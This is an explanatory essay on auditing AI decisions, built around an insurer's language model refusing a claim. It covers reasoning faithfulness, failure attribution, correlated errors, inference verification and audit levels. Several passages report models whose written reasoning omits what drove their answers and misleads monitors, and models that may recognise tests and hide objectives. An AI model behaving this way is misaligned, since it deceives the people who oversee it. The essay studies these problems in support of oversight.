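Even a complete record may not explain why the office refused the customer's water damage claim. Suppose the office had replaced its claims model with a language model that writes out reasons for its decisions, and had kept a complete record from March. The model's stated reasons for refusing the claim are that the customer sent no plumber's report, that a photograph shows old staining, and that the policy excludes gradual damage.

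An investigator reruns the claim on the same version of the model, changing one fact at a time. She runs each variant of the claim 20 times because a language model may give different outputs for the same input.

| Change to the file | Refusals in 20 runs | Do the written reasons include this fact? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | |
| Add a plumber's report | 3 | Yes |
| Remove the photograph of staining | 18 | Yes |
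| Change the customer's postcode | 4 | No |

The record accurately shows that the model wrote those reasons and then refused, but the reasons are a poor explanation of the refusal. The postcode had about as much effect as the missing report, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 19 to 4 less than once in 100,000 tests. The staining made almost no difference, so the customer could have spent weeks arguing about a photograph that had little effect on the decision.

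The test doesn't show why the postcode matters. The model may associate the area with flooding, fraud or poverty, and an insurer could defend some of these associations more easily than others.

### Testing written reasons

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what led to the output. The investigator tested for faithfulness by altering the input. If changing a fact changes the decision, faithful reasoning text should include that fact.

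Researchers also alter the reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then let the model finish. If a researcher changes "the policy excludes gradual damage" to "the policy covers gradual damage" and the model still rejects the claim, the rejection probably didn't depend on that sentence. It's hard to be sure, because the model may have noticed the mistake and ignored it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a long explanation isn't a sign of honesty.

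Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody plants a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible justification each time. The rate of such pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly with hints, so a model's good result on one test of faithfulness is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

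METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a more encouraging pattern in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. The claims office can't rely on this finding, because a model can use a postcode without working through it in writing.

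These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones aren't necessarily easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a reduction in monitorability (how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning). Reasoning text can mislead a person or model monitoring it, so an innocent-looking transcript doesn't prove that nothing went wrong.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

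A log may be better suited to the more modest task of finding which step of a long process went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the whole task succeed.

In an example from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, several agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The decisive error was at step 16. Their method finds such errors in four stages:

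1. Map which steps used the instructions or results of earlier ones.
2. Mark steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. Trace where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated or corrected it.
4. Have a language model choose the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the task.

Researchers commonly test these methods on Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The original methods found the exact step in 25.5% of cases in one part of the collection and 8.8% in the other, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

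Two newer collections differ from it in useful ways. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that researchers created by replaying the start of a successful run and then planting an error. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on its text cases. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures with much longer logs. The table gives some of the best results on each collection.

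| Collection | Errors | Average steps | Right agent | Exact step | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, text cases | Planted | 6 | 85% | 91% | Duan and colleagues |
| Who&When | Natural | 22 | 72% | 53% | Deng and colleagues |
| LongRCA | Natural | 156 | 51% | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |

The 91% is a poor guide to real investigations. On 218 natural failures from another collection, Duan and colleagues' method found the exact step only 27.1% of the time. It had far fewer examples to learn from there, which may explain part of the drop. But it still scored 86.8% on the planted errors after the researchers hid the task and masked the content words in the log, so planted errors seem to leave traces that have little to do with what went wrong.

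The method also did badly on agent frameworks that the researchers had left out of its training. It found the exact step in 49.0% of cases, while always choosing the last step would have scored 49.4%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* deals with this problem by reporting only how much a method improves on a guess based on position.

People often disagree about the cause too. When two annotators independently read the same LongRCA log, they named the same role in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in only 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then reviewed the disagreements to settle on one answer.

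One of the LongRCA cases shows how such disagreements can arise. An agent planning a trip mistook a nightly room price for the price of two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but left the room price unchanged. Under the benchmark's rule, the failure is traced to the earliest unrepaired error, which is the step where the agent misread the price. A manager might reasonably put more blame on the check, since it was meant to catch mistakes.

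Using a stronger model to read the logs hasn't helped much. On a 200-case sample of LongRCA, the best method found the exact step in 30.0% of cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and 27.0% with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) similarly reports 46.2% on Who&When with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash.

The contents of the log matter more. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from logs that include what each agent received as well as what it produced. However, Luo and colleagues found that showing a model the entire log was worse than showing it a selection. To make the selection, they worked back from the final result through the steps that contributed to it and replaced repeated text with references. On LongRCA, this raised exact-step accuracy from 17.9% to 21.8% with one model and used less than half as much text. The claims office should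 therefore store everything but give its investigators an organised extract.

An investigator who has to read the log anyway could still use these tools to decide where to start. In a test by Duan and colleagues on 126 short Who&When runs averaging about nine steps, the first choice was the faulty step 37.5% of the time, and the top three choices included it 77.8% of the time. Three steps picked at random would include it 34.6% of the time.

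Imperfect diagnoses can also help engineers improve a system. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions, and the agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the usual revision method.

Deciding who should pay for a failure requires stronger evidence. On LongRCA, the 51% accuracy in naming the responsible role is only 11 percentage points better than always naming the role most often at fault in that type of task. An office whose agents come from different suppliers shouldn't charge one of them for a failure on that basis. It would be better to correct the suspected step and rerun the task, if possible. *AgenTracer* describes using such reruns to label failures for training, but Luo and colleagues say they haven't tested whether correcting the steps they identify would repair the task.

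### What accountability requires

People disagree about what it takes to hold an organisation to account. One view is that records and counterfactual tests, which change a fact and rerun the decision, are enough. In this case, the investigator found the postcode's effect without knowing how the model works, and the office can now remove postcodes from the model's input and reconsider the claims it refused. A related proposal would license systems on verified performance, whether or not anyone can read their logic.

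Investigators can detect only the effects of changes they think to test. If a file contains 15 facts, changing each one separately takes 300 runs, at 20 runs per change. But this can miss facts that act together. If a customer missed the deadline and had also let her policy lapse, correcting either fact alone would leave the refusal in place. Testing every pair takes another 2,100 runs, and testing every combination takes over 650,000.

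Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues against relying on explanations produced after a decision. He cites Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that high-stakes decisions need models people can read directly, but thinks organisations in many fields can no longer avoid language models. His Glassbox proposal would use a language model to read the file and a Bayesian network to do the reasoning. The network is a diagram of facts and the dependencies between them, with a probability attached to each dependency.

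His example is an application for state benefits:

1. Experts and legal authorities draw the network in advance, with employment, income, residency and contributions leading to eligibility.
2. The language model reads the file and suggests a value for each. It is confident that the applicant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of regular income.
3. The network flags the conflict, and the language model looks at the income documents again.
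4. On the second reading the income signal disappears, and the network gives eligibility a probability of 0.87.
5. The applicant receives the full trace and can challenge a particular item, such as the record of contributions.

The network treats the language model's reading as evidence, not as fact. Suppose the rest of a claim file puts the probability that a pipe suddenly burst at 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the model's reading is four times as likely when the pipe burst as when it didn't, the odds rise to 6 to 1 and the probability to 0.86. A confident misreading therefore can't determine the conclusion alone. Leonelli says nobody yet knows how to derive a factor like that four properly from a language model's output.

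Postcodes could still affect the decision, even though a network for the claims office would not include them. The language model might be more likely to read "gradual damage" into files from certain areas, and the network's trace would record that reading without showing the postcode's influence. Leonelli concedes that a sound network can give systematically wrong results if the model feeding it misreads the text. He also warns that people may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with a well-structured trace. He hasn't built the system, so there are no results to show how often this would happen.

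A third position is that written reasons are useful evidence as long as they remain faithful. They are easy to produce and exist for every decision. In the March case, they correctly pointed to the missing report, which gave the investigator somewhere to start.

But a reader can't tell when the reasons stop being faithful, because unfaithful ones may read just as well. The office would have to keep testing. For example, it could change only the postcode in 300 randomly chosen refusals. If no decision changed, it could be 95% confident that changing the postcode this way would reverse fewer than 1% of its refusals. It would need a separate test for every other fact it was worried about, and would have to repeat every test whenever the provider updated the model.

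## What makes a check independent

The same model produces a decision and the written reasons for it, so both may contain the same mistake. But Premise 5 of the argument for the layers requires a second check that fails on different cases from the first. Whether a check fails on different cases depends on what it shares with the system it checks.

A check can be independent in three ways:

- Its errors are independent if a mistake by the system doesn't make a mistake by the check any more likely. Then Pr(both wrong) = Pr(system wrong) × Pr(check wrong).
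- Its evidence is independent if it uses facts from outside the file that the system read.
- Its interests are independent if whoever runs it gains nothing from one result rather than another.

Many checks have one of these and lack the others, as four possible checks on the refused water damage claim illustrate.

| Check | Errors | Evidence | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor has another of its models reread the file | Partly | No | No |
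| An office employee phones the plumber | Mostly | Yes | No |
| A consumer group reruns the claim on the same model | No | No | Yes |
| An ombudsman sends a surveyor to inspect the ceiling | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Checks that rely on the same evidence can also make the same errors. If a customer forges an invoice, two models from rival companies may both accept it, even if they work very differently.

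### A second model at the claims office

Suppose the office runs a second model on the 6,000 claims in its top band and sends every disagreement to a reviewer. The first model gets 180 of these claims wrong. The second is right on 90%, so it gets 600 wrong. How much the second model helps depends on how many of the 180 it also gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Second model repeats half of the errors |
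|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 162 | 90 |
| Errors that slip through | 18 | 90 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 582 | 510 |
| Cost of reviews at $12 | $8,928 | $7,200 |
| Saving on errors at $100 | $16,200 | $9,000 |
| Net saving | $7,272 | $1,800 |

These figures assume perfect reviewers. If reviewers err on 5% of the flagged claims, the office still saves about $3,550 when the errors are independent, but it loses $1,200 when the second model repeats half of them. To break even, the second model would have to catch 109 of the 180 errors.

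With only two possible decisions, the office can estimate the overlap from the number of disagreements, D:

shared errors = (180 + 600 − D) / 2

If the models disagree on 744 claims, they share 18 errors, and if they disagree on 600, they share 90. To estimate shared errors this way, the office needs to know both models' accuracy quite precisely, because misjudging the second model's accuracy by one percentage point shifts the estimate by 30 errors.

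### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers use the term N-version programming for the redundant software mentioned earlier, in which separate teams write the same program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it ran on a million more. The researchers compared each program's results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

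Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test just under 130 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together.

The students had made some of the same subtle mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults affected at least two programs, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Testing may also remove one-off slips and leave the misunderstandings that people share.

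A second program would still have been a good check. A pair-by-pair count of joint failures shows that a program picked at random failed on about 2% of the inputs where another failed, so it would have caught the other 98%. If the programs had failed independently, the overlap would have been 0.05%, and an engineer who assumed independence would have been far too optimistic. A vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time.

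The experiment covered one small task, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish whether two programs fail independently when a system must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that the programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, an engineer would need about three billion runs without a joint failure. They also reject treating independence as an axiom.

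### Language models share mistakes

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and people have started experimenting with this, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Models can also check each other's answers directly, so it matters how much their errors overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. For another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more often than chance too.

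Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or were more accurate. On the four-choice questions, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. Among the 349 models, sharing a company added about 7 points and accuracy about 1. An office that buys a better second model from a rival company may end up with more correlated errors than it expected. Part of the accuracy effect could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

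The claims office needs to know how often both models are wrong on the same claim. These percentages instead measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. When the only possible answers are "pay" and "refuse", two models that are both wrong always agree, so the percentages don't apply to the office.

A majority vote corrects fewer errors when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time.

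Disagreement among models can be useful even when a vote among them isn't. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so if a competent lawyer reviewed every disagreement, at most 1.6% of all questions would get a wrong answer that nobody queried. However, the lawyer might have to review a large share of the questions.

Shared errors also distort audits that use a model in place of a human labeller. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating one model's answers as the truth and marking other models against them. The model used as the judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The researchers recommend using true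 answers to correct for this with each pair of judge and model.

### Asking the same model again

A model that reviews its own answer has the same training, usually reads the same file and belongs to the same company, so it lacks all three kinds of independence. The programming agents discussed earlier had this problem and greatly overestimated how often work by the same model would succeed.

Self-review can make answers worse. In *Trust as a Trajectory Property*, Yu (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 88% to 56% when models criticised their own answers, and recovered to 90% when a different model did the checking. The drop resembles what happened when users argued with a model. A request for criticism may act as a hint that the answer is wrong.

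The preprint is weak evidence for the size of the effect because its experiments are small and partly simulated, and it has a single author and no peer review. Checking by a different model could work much less well where the two models share more errors. Yu also found that extra rounds of checking soon stopped helping, after about two with real models.

### Tests, proofs and outside evidence

Other checks don't rely on a model's judgement. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) separates formal checks, such as mathematical proofs, from empirical ones, such as trials and software tests. A formal check is decisive, but only within a defined system of rules. Tests give strong evidence about the cases they cover but may miss problems in other cases. Procedures in human institutions, such as appeals, are another kind of check.

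| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Same model again | The answer is stable | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
| Another model | Two models read the file the same way | Mistakes they share, and false or missing facts in the file |
| Tests and rules | The decision meets the listed conditions | Anything that nobody thought to list |
| Formal proof | A property holds for every possible input | Whether it is the right property, and whether the inputs are true |
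| Signed outside evidence | Named sources vouched for certain facts | Whether the sources were right, and whether the action was wise |

A written rule can stop the office from paying more than a policy's limit. It takes almost no computation, and its failures have little to do with how a language model reads a file. A proof could establish that the payment program never exceeds the limit, whatever anyone types into it, but no proof can establish from a claim file that a pipe burst, because the file could be wrong.

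Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes bringing in such facts through Institutional Attestation, which is based on how institutions control professionals. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid licence, but nobody has to monitor the doctor's thinking. Similarly, an AI agent could plan freely but would need signed evidence from outside sources to carry out certain actions.

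Suppose the office required such evidence before refusing a claim for missing documents:

1. The agent declares that it wants to refuse the claim. A control program, the hub, issues a random identifier for this one action and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each source. The delivery service confirms that the customer received a request for the plumber's report, and the document store confirms that no report arrived by the deadline. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
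3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed rule. It blocks the action unless the rule allows it.
4. If the rule allows it, the hub sends the refusal or gives the agent permission for that action only. It stores the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

The agent can't forge the statements because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys, and it can't reuse evidence from another claim because the identifier wouldn't match. If nobody had asked the customer for her plumber's report in March, the hub would have blocked the refusal.

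Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. A signature proves that a source made a statement, but the statement may be false or become outdated before the action takes place. Someone has to decide which actions need evidence and write a sensible rule for each. An agent could also reach a harmful goal through a series of individually permitted steps. Collecting the evidence takes time and money, so the method suits serious actions better than routine ones. The method so far has only a proof-of-concept implementation, with no measurements of how many bad actions it stops.

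### Which model produced the output?

The office's tests apply only to the model it tested. A provider that sells access to a language model could save money by running a smaller model, or by storing the model's numbers with less precision, while still charging for the advertised one. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), customers can't detect this from the visible text if it affects only a small share of requests.

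Statistical comparison is the cheapest way to look for a switch. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, reports a median detection rate of 77.4% with an average of ten samples per prompt, so in a typical case the test misses about one switch in four. It is the survey's only method that customers can use without the provider's help. But companies that sell closed models don't release copies, so for those models the office could only compare this month's answers with last month's, which would show only that something had changed.

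With trusted hardware, the provider runs the model in a protected area of the chip, and the chip signs a statement of what software it loaded. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that this protection cut the output of NVIDIA's H100 chips by 4% to 8%. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and measured a loss of 1% to 3% with the right settings and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they don't have independent interests.

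With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the provider or the chip. The provider proves mathematically that a particular model, run on the customer's prompt, gives this output, and the customer can check the proof without rerunning the model. Estimates of how long it takes to produce the proof vary widely. *DiFR* (2025) cites a projection of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, using a system called zkLLM. That projection assumes that each token needs its own proof, which takes 803 seconds. The figures for zkLLM in *Sable* (2026) imply that one such proof covers about 2,000 tokens, which would reduce the 18 days to under 15 minutes.

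Proofs have become much faster since then. At the rates *Sable* reports for its own method, a proof for 2,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds. Some of the speedup comes from a faster chip. The method also doesn't yet keep the model's weights secret, which a commercial provider would insist on. According to *Sable*, another system, FlashProve, is about as fast and does keep the weights secret.

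Other methods prove less but require less computation. The provider commits to a fingerprint of the numbers that the model computed along the way, and a verifier checks some of them. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this adds 0.97% to the provider's computing time for one family of models. A sampling method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Its security depends on statistical properties of neural networks that the researchers confirmed on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model.

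A valid proof can also be about the wrong model. Models normally run on decimal numbers with rounding, while many proof systems need whole numbers, so engineers first convert the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested its method on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the converted model agreed with the original only after the researchers kept more precision in part of the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* sets the goal of proving what runs in production, including any hidden prompts, without revealing the weights.

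*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offered trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs through the interface customers use to call a model. Ansari thinks trusted hardware could be available within two to three years, because the technology exists and the vendors just haven't built it into these products. He thinks proofs for the largest models still need research. Even a perfect proof would confirm only that the advertised model refused the water damage claim, not that the refusal was correct.

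### What outside auditors need

To verify a provider's broader claims about safety and security, auditors need access to its staff and records as well as its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Each successive level gives auditors more access and leaves them less to take on trust.

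| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, company documents, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
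| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models, data and decisions | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; also tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. A claims office couldn't commission such an audit, so it would have to rely on what auditors publish about its provider.

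Auditors' interests must also be more independent at higher levels. AAL-1 auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and bars auditors from depending on one client for their income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 calls for several teams with no shared dependencies, so that one team's blind spot or compromised tool doesn't affect the others. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could benefit if companies adopted its proposals.

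### The dispute over behavioural evidence

Researchers disagree about how much anyone can learn from testing a system's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, take the most sceptical view. Their argument has three premises:

1. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as hidden objectives.
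2. Behavioural tests record only what the model outputs.
3. A model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same outputs as a model that has none.

So passing the tests can't establish that the objective is absent. Like Wang's proof about audits without labels, the argument relies on two different cases producing identical data. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an outsider can't reproduce the check or the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or a specified ability.

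One objection is that a model has to recognise a test to behave differently during it. Models can recognise tests to some extent. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. An auditor can avoid this problem by sampling live decisions after the model has made them, because the model can't know which ones the auditor will pick. That works for the claims office, which makes thousands of similar decisions a month, but not for an objective that would affect the model's behaviour only in a rare situation, if a single occurrence would be a disaster.

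Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to examine models' internals as well. They cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 flags would be false alarms. A probe may also miss kinds of deception that were absent from its training examples, so finding nothing doesn't prove there was no deception. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for reading a model's internals aren't yet mature enough to close the gap, and they propose adding evidence from these methods to existing voluntary pre-release tests.

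Konrad and colleagues think it is a mistake to make understanding a model's internals the main condition for using it. They point out that society licenses surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, by testing them, monitoring results and withdrawing licences. Models can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In a field experiment, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right solution. Konrad and colleagues therefore want someone to authorise each specific use of a model, rather than approve the model in general.

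Their standard, Verification Coverage, has six components, each scored 0 or 1:

- most real cases fall within the authorised use
- someone or something can check the outputs
- the organisation monitors the system after release
- a named party is responsible
- affected people can get reasons and appeal
- the organisation has set conditions in advance for withdrawing the system

The overall score is the lowest of the six, so strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. The claims office would score 0 if it hadn't decided what error rate would make it switch the model off, even if it had good records, regular audits and an appeals process.

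The comparison with surgeons has limits. A bad surgeon harms only their own patients, while a fault in a popular model can affect every office that uses it on the same day. A model also has no career to lose. Konrad and colleagues respond to such worries by saying that they are comparing institutions, not minds, and that monitoring and withdrawal are meant to catch faults. A harder problem is that the six scores mostly record whether procedures exist, which is close to what Solozobov calls compliance evidence. An office could score 1 on everything while its reviewers approved claims without reading them.

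Both proposals allow the provider to supply much of the evidence. In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that a provider can't govern its own system at all. Courts, financial audits, bank supervision and drug approval all separate the judge from the party being judged. He adds that if a system that checks itself drifts, its judgement may drift too, because it has no outside standpoint. In his view, even a flawless internal check would lack legitimacy because nobody outside could verify it.

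Sawaf argues that access and independence are compatible, contrary to the usual objection that only the provider has enough access to see what its model is doing. He proposes an external judging layer between the model and its users, which would inspect every prompt and response and be accountable to public authorities instead of the provider. He says stricter laws wouldn't be enough on their own, because regulators would still depend on what providers chose to report.

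His argument about interests is stronger than his argument about errors. Failures in Knight and Leveson's programs were correlated, but a second program would still have caught nearly all of the first program's failures. A provider's internal check could likewise remove many mistakes, even if outsiders shouldn't treat it as conclusive.

If Sawaf's external layer used a language model to judge responses, it could make the same mistakes as the model it was judging, no matter who ran the layer. It would also have access only to prompts, outputs and actions, so Seth and Sankarapu's objection to behavioural tests would apply to it too. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper, which would have to explain how the layer could inspect the inside of a model that the provider controls.

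## How the layers depend on one another

The claims office can't judge the four layers separately, because each one uses what another produces:

- Routing relies on confidence scores.
- The office learns from audits whether it can trust those scores.
- Audits compare the scores in the decision records with labels.
- Most labels come from reviewers, who see only the claims that routing sends them.

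These dependencies form a loop, and a fault can travel all the way around it. Suppose reviewers accept a third of the middle band's recommendations unread and decide the rest correctly. If the office uses their answers as labels, the model will appear to be right on 88% of the band when it is actually right on 82%. Above 88%, automation is cheaper than review, so one more careless month could lead the office to automate the band. Reviewers would then stop seeing these claims, and the office would lose the labels that might have exposed the mistake.

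### The cascade of uncertainty

Solozobov describes a related chain, which he calls the cascade of uncertainty. His example is again a fraud check:

1. The system receives wrong or outdated data in the expected format, such as a transaction history with recent activity missing.
2. A transaction that should have a risk score of 0.85 gets 0.62, so it passes without review.
3. Its record looks just like the record of a harmless transaction.
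4. Monitoring shows nothing unusual, because scores and override rates stay stable.
5. Losses build up until a complaint, an inspection or a pattern in another system reveals them.

Customers usually complain when their payments are wrongly blocked, but Solozobov notes that people with no practical way to appeal, such as gig workers whose accounts a platform has closed, may leave no record of the error.

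He concedes that monitoring would catch many data faults at stage 4. For example, if a table stops updating, its values vary less than usual. The dangerous faults leave each variable's distribution unchanged. If a software error swapped claims histories between customers, many customers would have the wrong history, but the averages would stay the same.

Solozobov also proposes that a gap in the evidence at one stage makes later evidence progressively worse. His example shows an error passing from stage to stage, but not growing. Later stages can also correct errors, as when a reviewer phones the plumber.

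To test the proposition, he says, researchers would have to supply the known truth at each stage, so that they could separate inherited faults from new ones. The claims office could do this with a random sample of claims:

1. Establish the true facts and the right decision for each claim from outside sources.
2. Count the faults in the inputs, scores, routes and reviews.
3. Correct the inputs, rerun the claims and count again. Then do the same for the scores and the routes.
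4. Treat the faults that disappear after a correction as inherited from that stage.

A test would support Solozobov's proposition if inherited faults became more common or more serious at each stage, and would count against it if reviewers removed most of them. He hasn't run such a test, and he limits the proposition to missed cases in yes-or-no risk scoring.

### Selective labels

The office knows least about its top band, where the model decides 6,000 claims a month that no reviewer sees. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which cases get a label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the problem with bail, the main example in Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2017 paper on it. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

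The office has labels only for the two lower bands, where the model is right on 3,060 of the 4,000 claims. Overall accuracy could therefore be from 30.6%, if every automated decision is wrong, to 90.6%, if they are all right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs two assumptions to get a single estimate. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a case is labeled must be unrelated to its true answer, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. The office's threshold violates the second assumption because a claim scored 0.98 has no chance of review.

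Extrapolating from labelled cases to unlabelled ones can fail badly. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, using only patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive heart test. Among tested patients, the models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass surgery with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUROC for serious heart problems within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance.

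The two outcomes differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But models trained to detect conditions that show up clearly on an ECG still had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which an ECG can miss, had an AUROC of 0.31.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to information that doctors have but the model doesn't. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs, and 100 of them have a condition that the ECG can't show. Doctors test 90 of those 100 because of their symptoms, and 90 of the other 900. Half of the tested patients have the condition, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. A model trained on the tested patients could learn to treat a normal-looking ECG as a sign of the condition.

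Retraining on selected cases can make a model worse. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model gets labels only for cases it accepts, and all of those turn out well. Because the data contain no failures, retraining pushes the model to its most extreme setting.

### Random audits of automated claims

The random checks of automated claims mentioned earlier would fix this because they give every claim a known chance of getting a label. A 2% audit of the top band covers 120 claims a month and costs $1,440. The office should expect to find 3.6 errors at the band's usual error rate of 3%, or 7.2 if the rate doubled.

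Those numbers are too close together for one month's audit to be reliable. Seven or more errors turn up in about 7% of months even when nothing has changed, and an alarm set at seven would miss a doubling in about four months out of ten. The table shows how much additional labels help.

| Claims checked | Errors expected at 3% | Errors expected at 6% | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubling |
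|---|---|---|---|---|---|
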